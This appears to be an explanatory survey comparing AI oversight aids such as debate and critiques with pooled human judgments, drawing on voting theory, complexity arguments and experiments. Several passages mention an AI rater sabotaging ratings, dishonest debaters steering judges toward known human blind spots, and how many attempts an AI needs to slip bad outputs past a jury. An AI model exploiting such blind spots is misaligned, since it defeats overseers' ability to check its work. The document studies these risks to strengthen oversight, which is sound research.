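# AI oversight aids compared with pooled unaided human judgments

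## What is being compared

Developers who train and test AI systems rely on people to judge whether outputs are right, and the outputs are getting harder to judge. Researchers have proposed oversight aids, which give the reviewer AI help such as a debate between two AI systems, a written critique, or a collection of evidence. A simpler way to improve judgments is to ask several people independently, without AI, and combine their answers. Experiments can test whether oversight aids do better than this, but the result depends a good deal on how the experimenter sets up the comparison.

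A person checking an AI's output can be given an AI assistant, or several people can check it without one and pool their judgments. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had paid online reviewers mark 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. In an answer about why some lakes are green, for example, a reviewer might have to judge the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae." The researchers also built an assistant that searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons through each claim and offers a verdict. Suppose the budget for each sentence covers either the assistant or four more reviewers. One reviewer could decide after seeing what the assistant found, or five could each do their own research and decide by majority vote. To choose between these options, a manager needs to know whether the assisted reviewer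 is more accurate than the five-person majority, not just whether the assistant makes a single reviewer more accurate.

### The aids and the judgments they serve

Much of AI training depends on judgments like these. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the reviewers cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this procedure teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

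Developers often have another AI do the rating. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between expensive human labels and machine labels that can be brittle or exploitable. Jain and colleagues expect people to stay involved even if AI raters become better overall. Human values change, and someone has to consult people about new situations. A sufficiently capable AI rater might also sabotage the ratings. Where AI raters take over the labelling, developers still use human judgments to train and test them.

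The research field is called scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than us at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also gives an older definition, from Amodei and colleagues (2016), which concerns making good use of limited human oversight. If the problem is scarce human attention, as in the older definition, an aid competes with five reviewers for the same money. If the problem is that nobody available has the knowledge, five people who lack it may do little better than one, and an aid that supplies it has an advantage that adding reviewers cannot match. The evidence on either point comes from experiments, since *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case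 of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might never have thought of the passport but can follow the exchange. Debate works as an aid if, as Michael and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

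Consultancy uses one advocate instead of two. A single AI system argues for one answer, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Michael and colleagues, who used both people and GPT-4 as the expert, assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time to create a worst-case version of training on human feedback. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate. Because the judge hears only one side, which is wrong half the time, a judge who does better with debate than with consultancy might have done just as well with no advocate at all.

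A critique model is an AI system trained or prompted to point out flaws in an output. The reviewer reads the output and the critique together and makes the final decision. AI-assisted review is the most loosely defined category. It includes the chat assistant that people could question freely in Bowman and colleagues' study, and the search results and quotations in the fact-checking case.

### Six conditions

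A full comparison would test the same items under six conditions. In the first, one unaided person judges the sentence about algae. In the second, several unaided people judge it separately, and the experimenter pools their answers. In the third, the AI judges it alone. The fourth and fifth repeat the first two, but with the AI helping each person. In the sixth, people and the AI judge it independently, and a rule combines the results into a hybrid vote. Bowman and colleagues reported the first five conditions. Jain and colleagues reported all six, though not all on the same set of sentences.

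Each pair of conditions answers its own question.

| Comparison | What a difference tells the experimenter |
|---|---|
| One aided person and one unaided person | Whether the aid helps. It does not show that the aid beats hiring more people |
| Several unaided people, pooled, and one unaided person | What extra people are worth without any AI |
| One aided person and several unaided people, pooled | Which to buy in the fact-checking case |
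| One aided person and the AI alone | Whether the person improves on the AI |
| Several aided people, pooled, and several unaided people, pooled | Whether the aid still adds something once pooling has cancelled the scattered mistakes |
| A hybrid vote and the AI alone | Whether human judgments carry information that the AI lacks |
| A hybrid vote and aided people, pooled | Whether people should see the AI's view before they answer |

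The same result can count as a success or a failure depending on which comparison is used, as wider research on people working with AI shows. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a gain the paper calls human augmentation. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, so on average there was no human-AI synergy, the paper's term for a gain on this second comparison.

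Their update (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers only generative AI and found the same pattern in almost entirely new studies, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, so for more than nine in ten we can't tell whether the person added anything to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the 171 may also be an unusual sample.

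In one experiment from the 2024 review, for example, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's predictions, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. On a bird-identification task with the same design, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. Neither augmentation nor synergy involves a comparison with a pooled group, so an aid could pass both tests and still be less accurate than the pooled judgments of five people working separately.

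Hybrid votes are worth including because AI advice can harm a person's judgment as well as help it. An aided person may accept the advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). Neither can happen in a hybrid vote, because nobody sees the advice. Jain and colleagues used a simple hybrid rule that took the AI's rating when its confidence was high and the human majority's when it was low. Giving people AI assistance may also make pooling their judgments less effective. Five reviewers who have all read the same misleading summary are liable to make the same mistake, and a vote among them will not remove it.

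"Unaided" also means different things in different studies. In the fact-checking study, unaided reviewers could search the web. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges answered questions about a short story they were not allowed to read, and in 91% of debates they started with between 45% and 55% confidence in each of the two possible answers. Pooling a hundred of those initial judgments would still yield only a guess. For a task like that, the informative comparison is between debate and a group of people who can read the story for as long as the budget allows.

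### The nominal group

Psychologists ran into the same problem of baselines in the 1950s. Osborn had claimed in an influential book on brainstorming that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958 by having people brainstorm for twelve minutes, either in groups of four or alone. They then merged the lists of four people who had worked alone, removed the duplicates, and treated the result as the output of one group, which psychologists call a nominal group. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that worked together.

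Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 experiments that compared interacting groups with nominal groups, whose members work alone and have their ideas pooled. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the four ties all involved groups of two. In their first experiment, with 48 schoolboys in Tübingen, interacting groups of four who expected individual assessment produced 32 ideas on average in fifteen minutes, while nominal groups under the same instruction produced 84. Each condition had only three groups, but the gap is very large. A later experiment traced most of the loss to production blocking, which means that only one member of a group can speak at a time and the others have to wait. *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples* reports the same pattern among 48 research scientists and 48 advertising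 staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company, where 23 of 24 groups produced more different ideas when their members worked alone.

None of this predicts how an oversight aid will fare. A person reading an AI's critique does not have to wait for a turn to speak. Brainstorming also rewards a long list, whereas a reviewer has to settle on one answer. In *Productivity is not enough*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) noted that the case for nominal groups had rested only on studies of generating ideas, not selecting them. The experimental design does carry over. Had Taylor and colleagues compared a group of four only with one person, they would have mixed up the effect of talking with the effect of having four people. Similarly, an experiment that compares an aided reviewer only with a single unaided one doesn't show what the same effort would have achieved if spent on extra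 people.

Research on groups came to treat different comparisons as separate questions. In a review of the experiments, Gayle Hill distinguished comparing a group with an individual, with the most competent of several individuals, with the pooled answers of several individuals, and with a mathematical model of how the group should perform. In AI oversight, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* asked as early as 2019 whether teams of judges would do better than individuals, and named majority vote as the simplest option to try.

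### Matching the cost

Taylor and colleagues could easily make their comparison fair, because four people working for twelve minutes use the same resources whether or not they talk. An AI aid changes how long each judgment takes and adds computing costs, so aided and unaided judgments don't automatically use the same resources. An experimenter can equalise the number of people, the person-minutes, or the total money spent, including computing costs.

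Debates in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were 68% as long as consultancies, so judges had less to read. Jain and colleagues collected about 25 ratings per paid hour from unaided reviewers and about 15 from reviewers who saw the AI's evidence. The second group worked only on sentences about which the AI was unsure, so the slowdown may owe more to the sentences than to the evidence. The researchers also sampled their AI 50 times for each sentence, and counting reviewers would leave out that computation. They had also trained the AI on demonstrations written by skilled raters. Whether to include that one-off expense depends on how many sentences the AI will eventually be used for.

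An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Reviewers earn $20 an hour, the minimum that Bowman and colleagues report for theirs. An unaided judgment takes three minutes, costs $1 and is right 70% of the time. An aided judgment takes nine minutes because the reviewer has to read a debate. It costs $5 ($3 in wages and $2 in computing) and is right 80% of the time.

| What is equal | Unaided people for the price of one aided person | Accuracy of unaided people, pooled | Accuracy of one aided person |
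|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1 | 70% | 80% |
| Person-minutes (9) | 3 | 78% | 80% |
| Money ($5) | 5 | 84% | 80% |

The aid does much better than the pool at equal headcount, slightly better at equal time, and worse at equal cost. The figures for three and five people assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently, which favors the pool. If shared mistakes held the five to 79%, the aid would do better on all three measures. A faster and cheaper aid would also change the comparison. With two minutes of reading and ten cents of computing, an aided judgment would cost about 77 cents, less than an unaided one, and $5 would buy six.

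Which measure to use depends on which resource runs out first. For a company that recruits raters from an online pool of thousands, that is usually money. A company that needs specialists in a narrow branch of cryptography may not be able to find four more reviewers at any price, in which case the fair comparison is between ways of using the available specialists' hours.

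## What pooling and debate can do in theory

In the invented example above, reviewers who were each right 70% of the time reached 78% as a group of three and 84% as a group of five. Those figures follow from a calculation that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, and they hold only if reviewers make mistakes independently. Real reviewers tend to fail on the same items, which can eliminate the gain from pooling or make the group less accurate than a single reviewer. The theory of debate comes from computer science and concerns what a judge of limited ability can settle when two stronger opponents argue the question.

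### Majority votes

Suppose each of n judges, with n odd, independently picks the right one of two answers with probability p. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. The majority's accuracy is the sum of these chances for every k above n/2. With three judges at 60%, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Five judges reach 68.3%, and reaching 88% takes about 33. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches 100% if p is above one half and zero if p is below it.

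That second possibility matters because some items are harder than others. Suppose half the items in a set are easy, and people get them right 90% of the time. The other half contain a trap, and people get them right only 30% of the time. The average person still scores 60%.

| Judges | Majority accuracy, 60% on every item | Majority accuracy, 90% on half and 30% on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
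| 3 | 64.8% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 57.7% |
| 33 | 88% | 50.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |

Pooling five judges' answers raises accuracy on the easy items from 90% to 99% but lowers it on the trap items from 30% to 16%. As more judges are added, accuracy approaches 100% on the easy items and 0% on the trap items.

In general, the accuracy of an unlimited crowd is the share of items on which most people are right. That share can vary widely even when the average person scores 60%. It is 100% if everyone has a 60% chance of being right on every item, but barely above 20% if everyone always gets just over a fifth of the items right and does slightly worse than a coin toss on the rest. An experimenter therefore can't calculate a pooled unaided baseline from the average accuracy of single reviewers, and has to collect several people's answers to each item.

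### Correlated errors

Judges' errors are correlated partly because some items are harder than others. In the example, if one judge misses an item, it probably contains a trap, so the next judge will probably miss it too. The correlation between any two judges' errors in the example is 0.375. Shared reading or training can raise the correlation further.

When an experimenter averages judges' numerical estimates, correlation between their errors makes the averaging less effective. If every judge's error has the same variance and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average of n estimates is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one judge. If the errors were independent, it would be 1/n times that variance. The n correlated judges are therefore equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, a figure statisticians call the effective number. With r at 0.1, five judges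 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and no crowd is equivalent to more than ten. With r at 0.375, five judges are equivalent to two, and the limit for any crowd is about 2.7.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine AI models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall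 in accuracy.

Kohli also lists effective numbers for human annotators, between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The higher human numbers are limited evidence for pooling people, because the answer key in these datasets is the majority vote of 100 people. A mistake that most people share would be marked correct, so the comparison can't detect the human errors that harm a vote most.

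The effective number describes averages, but for votes theorists use a correction based on the beta-binomial distribution, which lets the chance of a right answer vary from item to item. Each item's chance, q, is drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/r − 1. The judges vote independently on that item with accuracy q, and averaging Condorcet's formula over the distribution of q gives the jury's accuracy. When r is close to zero, q stays close to p and the result is close to Condorcet's. When r is close to one, q is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the judges nearly always vote the same way and the jury is barely better than one judge.

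Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this correction on juries of repeated samples from a single AI model, which chose the better of two responses. On LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the independence formula missed the jury's actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, and the correction reduced this error to 0.8 points. On another benchmark, PandaLM, the correction reduced it from 9.3 points to 0.4. The correlations were high, at 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models on LLMBar and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

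Yang and colleagues estimated each correlation from the same votes whose majority they then predicted, so the test is better evidence for the formula's shape than for its ability to predict the results of a new jury. Repeated samples of one model are far more alike than different people would be. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so mixing models was not enough to remove the correlation.

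Even a well-measured correlation doesn't determine whether a vote helps, because two sets of items with the same average accuracy and the same correlation can differ on this. In the example with the traps, the average accuracy is 60% and the correlation is 0.375. From these figures, the beta-binomial formula predicts an accuracy of 61.9% for five judges and 63% for an unlimited crowd. The true figures are 57.7% and 50%, so voting lowers accuracy. The prediction is wrong because the example's items fall into two separate blocks, while a beta distribution spreads them out smoothly.

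### Averages

Averaging is safer than voting, at least by one measure. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if its expected squared error is no larger than that of a judge drawn at random from it:

E[(C − Y)²] ≤ E[(P − Y)²]

Here Y is the true value, C is a weighted average of the judges' estimates, and P is the estimate of the randomly drawn judge. The draw may favor some judges, for instance those with a good record. Written out, with the variance of Y cancelling from both sides, the condition is:

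(bias of C)² + Var(C) − 2Cov(C, Y) ≤ the average over judges of [(bias)² + Var − 2Cov(estimate, Y)]

The average on the right weights each judge by their chance of being drawn. Var(C) grows as the judges' estimates become more correlated. Bias affects both sides, but in the crowd's average one judge's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

If the weights are equal and every judge is equally likely to be drawn, the condition always holds. Say the true value is 50 and two judges answer 40 and 70. Their average, 55, has a squared error of 25, while the judges' own squared errors are 100 and 400, or 250 on average. If they answer 60 and 80 instead, both are too high and their average, 70, has a squared error of 400. That is still below the 500 expected from a randomly chosen judge, but well above the better judge's 100. A crowd can therefore be wise in this sense and still be badly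 wrong, as Davis-Stober and colleagues found in earlier data on sports betting. The bettors had a systematic bias, but their average was more accurate than a randomly chosen bettor.

They also found that a crowd gains most when its members' errors run in opposite directions, so adding a less skilled judge who makes unusual mistakes can help more than adding another good judge who makes the usual ones. They would prefer a single judge only when the best one can be identified with certainty.

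None of this guarantees that a majority vote will be right more often than a single judge. In the example with the traps, an unlimited crowd divides 90 to 10 in favor of the right answer on easy items and 30 to 70 on the others. If those shares are treated as probabilities, the crowd's average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.40 for a single judge who commits fully to one answer. But the crowd's majority decisions are right only 50% of the time, compared with 60% for the single judge. Experiments on the same people could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they scored probabilities or decisions.

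### Judges who share evidence

So far the judges have answered separately. Letting them talk might help, since each may know something the others don't. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models a group in which each juror holds a random handful of evidence and supports the option that more of it favours. The better option is the one with more evidence in total. Any juror who disagrees with the current majority reveals all their evidence for their own side, and everyone then updates.

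In their smallest example, there are five pieces of evidence for option A and four for option B, and each of three jurors draws three pieces. A juror judging from three pieces alone backs A, the better option, about 60% of the time. Two jurors start out favoring A and one favors B, so a majority vote would pick A. The dissenter then reveals two pieces of evidence for B that the others lacked, and both switch to B. The group is now unanimous for the worse option, so nobody has a reason to argue for A.

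Before anyone speaks, Bauer and Haret's model reduces to Condorcet's theorem, so a very large group starts with a correct majority. The majority often swings to the wrong side as the minority reveals its evidence, then swings back if enough supporters of the better option remain and reveal theirs. Bauer and Haret's small group went wrong because only one side had made its case. Debate avoids this by giving each answer its own advocate.

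### The complexity argument for debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and supported it with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory solving a problem takes. In their model, the judge can only do computations that take polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Many questions appear to need exponentially many steps, which would be too many for this judge. But if two debaters play perfectly, the judge can correctly decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

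*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches the proof, which works by repeated halving. Suppose a computation takes about a million steps, and one debater, Alice, claims that it ends in "yes". She states what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point. If her claim is false, at least one half must contain an error, and her opponent Bob picks a half that contains one. Alice then states the memory at the middle of that half, Bob picks again, and after 20 rounds they are disputing a single step, which the judge checks. If Alice's claim is true, she can state the memory correctly every time, and Bob will never reach a faulty step. Whichever debater is right can therefore always win.

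Adding more judges of the same kind does not provide this. A thousand polynomial-time judges can do about a thousand times as much work as one, and counting their votes is easy, so the group is still only a polynomial-time judge. People could instead divide the labor, with Alice writing out all million steps and a million people checking one each, but the work would grow in proportion to the length of the computation. When Bob chooses the step to check, doubling the length adds only one round.

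Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. In the protocol they call cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob points to one result that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location Bob gave, then Alice's result and its two inputs. For a computation with s operations, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. They prove that for any problem that debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input size, which they put at around 20 for an input of a million bits. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, no protocol can do much better, even if the judge samples at random.

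The count is in bits of text, so it does not mean that a human answers 20 questions. Most of the 23 bits in the example spell out where Bob is pointing. The count also leaves out how long a person needs to understand the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and leave open how the count would change if the protocol had to consult people about their values. Another line of work, called doubly-efficient debate, needs only a single human judgment. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that when a problem breaks down into a tree of sub-problems, the debaters in doubly-efficient debate may have to work through the whole tree, which is usually infeasible.

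For the guarantee to hold, the question must also break down into steps, the judge must get the last step right, and Bob must be able to find an error wherever there is one. Using debate to train a real system adds further requirements. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) depends on four claims: the AI has become good at the debate game, being good at it implies being mostly honest, that honesty lasts through deployment, and the setting tolerates some errors.

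### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a problem with the assumption that Bob can always find the error. Suppose Alice easily builds an argument with a thousand steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong, but he can only guess at the bad step, so 999 times out of a thousand the judge will look at a sound step and decide for Alice. The judge can't infer from Bob's failure that the argument is sound, because Bob would almost always fail whether it was sound or not.

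Extra judges help a little here, because each one can check another step. But it still takes 500 of them, all checking different steps, to have an even chance of finding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way around this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each, so he no longer has to know exactly which one is false. The method works only for claims that can be broken down in a stable way, meaning small errors about the parts do not overturn the whole. Irving has said that it also requires compactness, and that Alice must be able to answer her own claims correctly. According to Li and colleagues, the guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on how Alice cheats.

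Li and colleagues get a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Suppose both sides agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it. Alice claims that 66 of them meet both conditions. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. Even if Bob can't tell which ones are false, he has at least about a one in four chance of finding one by picking at random. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers, a single false claim would be enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that Alice's breakdown of the question into smaller claims is too sensitive to a few errors, and Alice loses if he is right.

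The paper measures this with a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, which is about 4 in the first case. If each paper's correctness breaks down into 99 further claims, and each of those into 99 more, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. Bob's random path still has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of ending on a false one. Repeating the debate 190 times would expose a dishonest Alice with 95% probability, and a person judges only one claim each time. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can consult human judgment but not look inside it.

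This leaves out arguments in which every step is essential, like the thousand-step argument above, where ρ equals the number of steps. How often important questions have sturdier arguments is an empirical matter, and Irving thinks experiments so far have been too weak to show whether obfuscation is a problem in practice.

Pooling could also be useful inside a debate, as the repeated version shows. Suppose the person who judges the final claim makes a random mistake 1% of the time. Over 190 debates, an honest Alice would lose about two and a dishonest one as few as five, which is a small difference. If five people judged each final claim independently and voted, an honest Alice would almost never lose, while a dishonest one would still lose about three. This would take 950 human judgments, which is far fewer than 970,299. Experimenters can combine the two methods in other ways. In *Humans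 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges of debates also voted or deliberated.

### Noise and systematic error

The vote among five works because the mistakes in this example are random. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) distinguishes noisy human answers, which can be corrected by asking the same person again or asking others and combining the answers, from systematically wrong ones, which can only be avoided by asking a different question. The errors on the trap items above are systematic. Adding more people will never correct them, but a debater could in principle lead the judge to the same conclusion by a route that avoids the trap.

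Debate doesn't do this automatically, because a dishonest debater can also choose the route and will do best by steering towards questions that people get wrong. Irving's proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob picks a set of questions no larger than that fraction. Whenever the debate depends on a human answer to one of them, he may replace the answer with anything he likes. Alice can then win only if she has an argument that would survive errors on any such set of questions.

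Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on one answer, he overrules it and wins. If it depends on the majority of 600 answers, 450 of which favor her, he can reverse at most 100, leaving her with 350, which is still a majority. Like the protocol of Li and colleagues, the rule rewards robust arguments, but it guards against the judge's mistakes rather than the debaters' limited ability to find errors.

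A list of every question Bob would overrule could be impossibly long. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate starts and asking the copy, nicknamed Cliff, about each question as it comes up. Sampling questions at random would show whether Cliff overrules too many. But Cliff would have to foresee a lot about how the debate might go.

The fraction of questions that people get wrong also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily face. But trained debaters may produce very strange questions, and if most of these fall within that 1%, the judge will be wrong most of the time. Measuring the error rate on the questions that debates produce would deal with this, and those questions can at least be collected.

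Someone still has to determine how often the human answers are wrong. Wei Dai objected that experiments cannot verify this for many important questions, because their right answers are unknown. In a second objection, Wei Dai replaced the human judge with a machine that always knows whether a given computer program will eventually stop. A debate about one program depends on only a tiny fraction of the questions the machine could be asked, so Bob could overrule all the relevant answers without exceeding his limit. Alice would then lose even when she was right, unless she could prove her point without the machine.

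Irving answered the first objection with two suggestions. For some questions, developers could get better answers by spending more, for instance on a team of experts with plenty of time, and compare ordinary answers with those. Failing that, they could raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it a little. Irving concedes that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε for convenience rather than safety. The first is better but has the same weakness as Kohli's answer key. If the experts share a mistake with everyone else, the comparison will miss it, and the measured ε will be too low.

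### Juries under optimization

People may also err on a larger fraction of items once developers train an AI on human verdicts. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that, because training rewards whatever reviewers approve, the mistakes that remain will mostly be those reviewers are least likely to notice. They add that AI systems can make mistakes unlike any that people make, which reviewers may not think to look for.

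Replacing a single judge with a jury can make oversight harder to fool, because an output has to get past several people with different blind spots. How well this works depends on how much the blind spots overlap. Suppose each judge would wrongly approve 10% of the bad outputs an AI might produce. If the judges' blind spots are unrelated, a majority of five would approve about 0.9% of them. An AI would then need about 117 attempts on average to get a bad output past the jury, compared with about ten for a single judge, but training runs involve far more than 117 attempts.

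If half of each judge's blind spot is common to all of them, the jury approves 5.1% of the bad outputs, and the AI needs only about 20 attempts to get one approved. Adding more judges would never bring the approval rate below 5%, because every judge approves the outputs in the shared blind spot.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, and a jury helps with some more than others. It can average out some of the inconsistency in people's judgments. It does nothing for limited attention, since it uses several people's time on each item, and it does little for questions that need expertise none of the jurors has. Debate can help with those questions only if the jurors can follow the arguments and the debaters can check them.

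Evidence can be correlated, just as judges can. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI-generated research will share model weights, training data and methods, so ten results supporting a conclusion may count for far fewer independent ones, as in the formula for the effective number. They think debate and similar protocols may fail here because none has a good way to combine correlated evidence. In the example of the 99 papers, the protocol checks whether each paper is correct and supports the claim, then treats a majority as enough reason to believe it. If most of the papers repeat one flawed method that the judge also accepts, an honest Bob can't point to any flaw the judge would recognize.

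## How much pooling improves human judgment

The overlap between real people's mistakes has to be measured because it can't be derived from theory. In studies using questions with known answers, the effects of pooling range from gains of more than 20 percentage points to losses of about the same size. Several of the tasks resemble AI oversight because the judges have to weigh evidence about a case or decide whether a claim is true.

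### Doctors

*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practice on cases written by other users. Each user reads the patient's history and test results and lists possible diagnoses from most to least likely. To combine several users' lists, the study gave one point to each user's first diagnosis, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on, then added up the points for each diagnosis. It counted a person or group as right if any of their top three diagnoses matched the case author's.

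Individuals were right on 62.5% of cases, groups of two on 75.0%, groups of five on 80.3% and groups of nine on 85.6%. Adding a second person raised accuracy by 12.5 points, while going from five people to nine raised it by about five. Under stricter scoring, where each user contributed one diagnosis and the group could give only one, groups of nine were still 19.7 points more accurate than individuals.

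This may be partly because a diagnosis can be wrong in many ways. Two doctors who are both wrong will often name different diseases, so the right answer needs only a few votes to win. If reviewers can only mark an AI's sentence as accurate or inaccurate, all the wrong votes go to the same answer. Adding a second voter then doesn't help, because a coin toss has to settle any disagreement.

Barnett and colleagues also compared groups with specialists. On 166 cases, specialists working alone in their own field were right 66.3% of the time, pairs of doctors from other fields 77.7%, and groups of nine 85.5%. Single doctors from other fields scored 63.9%, so these cases can't have required much specialist knowledge. The results are therefore only weak evidence that a company short of specialists could use several generalists instead.

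According to *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, the experts who write the cases know the right diagnosis from later follow-up, so the answer key doesn't depend on popular opinion, unlike the one in Kohli's data on human annotators. However, the platform revises or removes cases that several users report as unclear, which may have eliminated some cases that a group would have gotten wrong.

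Pooled judgments also beat the average doctor more easily than the best one. Kurvers and colleagues (2016) examined this using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* reports that groups did better than their best member only when the members were about equally accurate. Suppose three doctors who make independent mistakes are right 75%, 70% and 70% of the time. Their majority is right 80.5% of the time, more often than any of them alone. If they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, less often than the first doctor alone. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same pattern for images of the lower spine, and recommends pooling when nobody knows how accurate each reader is.

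### Lay crowds and fact-checkers

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested whether untrained people could do the work of professional fact-checkers. They used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three fact-checkers researched every article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines.

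All three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49.3% of the articles. The correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy ratings averaged 0.62, which Allen and colleagues used as their benchmark. When laypeople could see who had published the article, the average rating of eight of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly lower than the benchmark. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66, which is significantly higher than the benchmark.

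This comparison gives the crowd an advantage. The 0.62 is the correlation between two fact-checkers, but the 0.66 is the correlation between the crowd and the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy and so easier to agree with. If every pair of fact-checkers correlates at 0.62, a fourth fact-checker of the same quality would correlate at 0.62/√((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3), or about 0.72, with the average of the other three. By that standard, 22 laypeople come close to matching one fact-checker but don't quite do so.

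Lay ratings are still quick and cheap. Each took about 36 seconds, so 22 took about 13 minutes in total, and ten cost about $0.90. The fact-checkers could spend up to 30 minutes on each article in their trial round. Ratings from a crowd of 26 laypeople correctly classified articles as true or not true about 83% of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous and 74% of the time when they hadn't. Allen and colleagues stress that individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well.

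### Crowds of people and crowds of AI samples

In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-4o on two tests of emotion recognition. Each question shows a photograph of a person's eyes and offers four words for what that person might be feeling. On average, people were right 71% of the time on the original test and 62% on a newer one with more racially diverse faces. GPT-4o was right 90% and 83% of the time.

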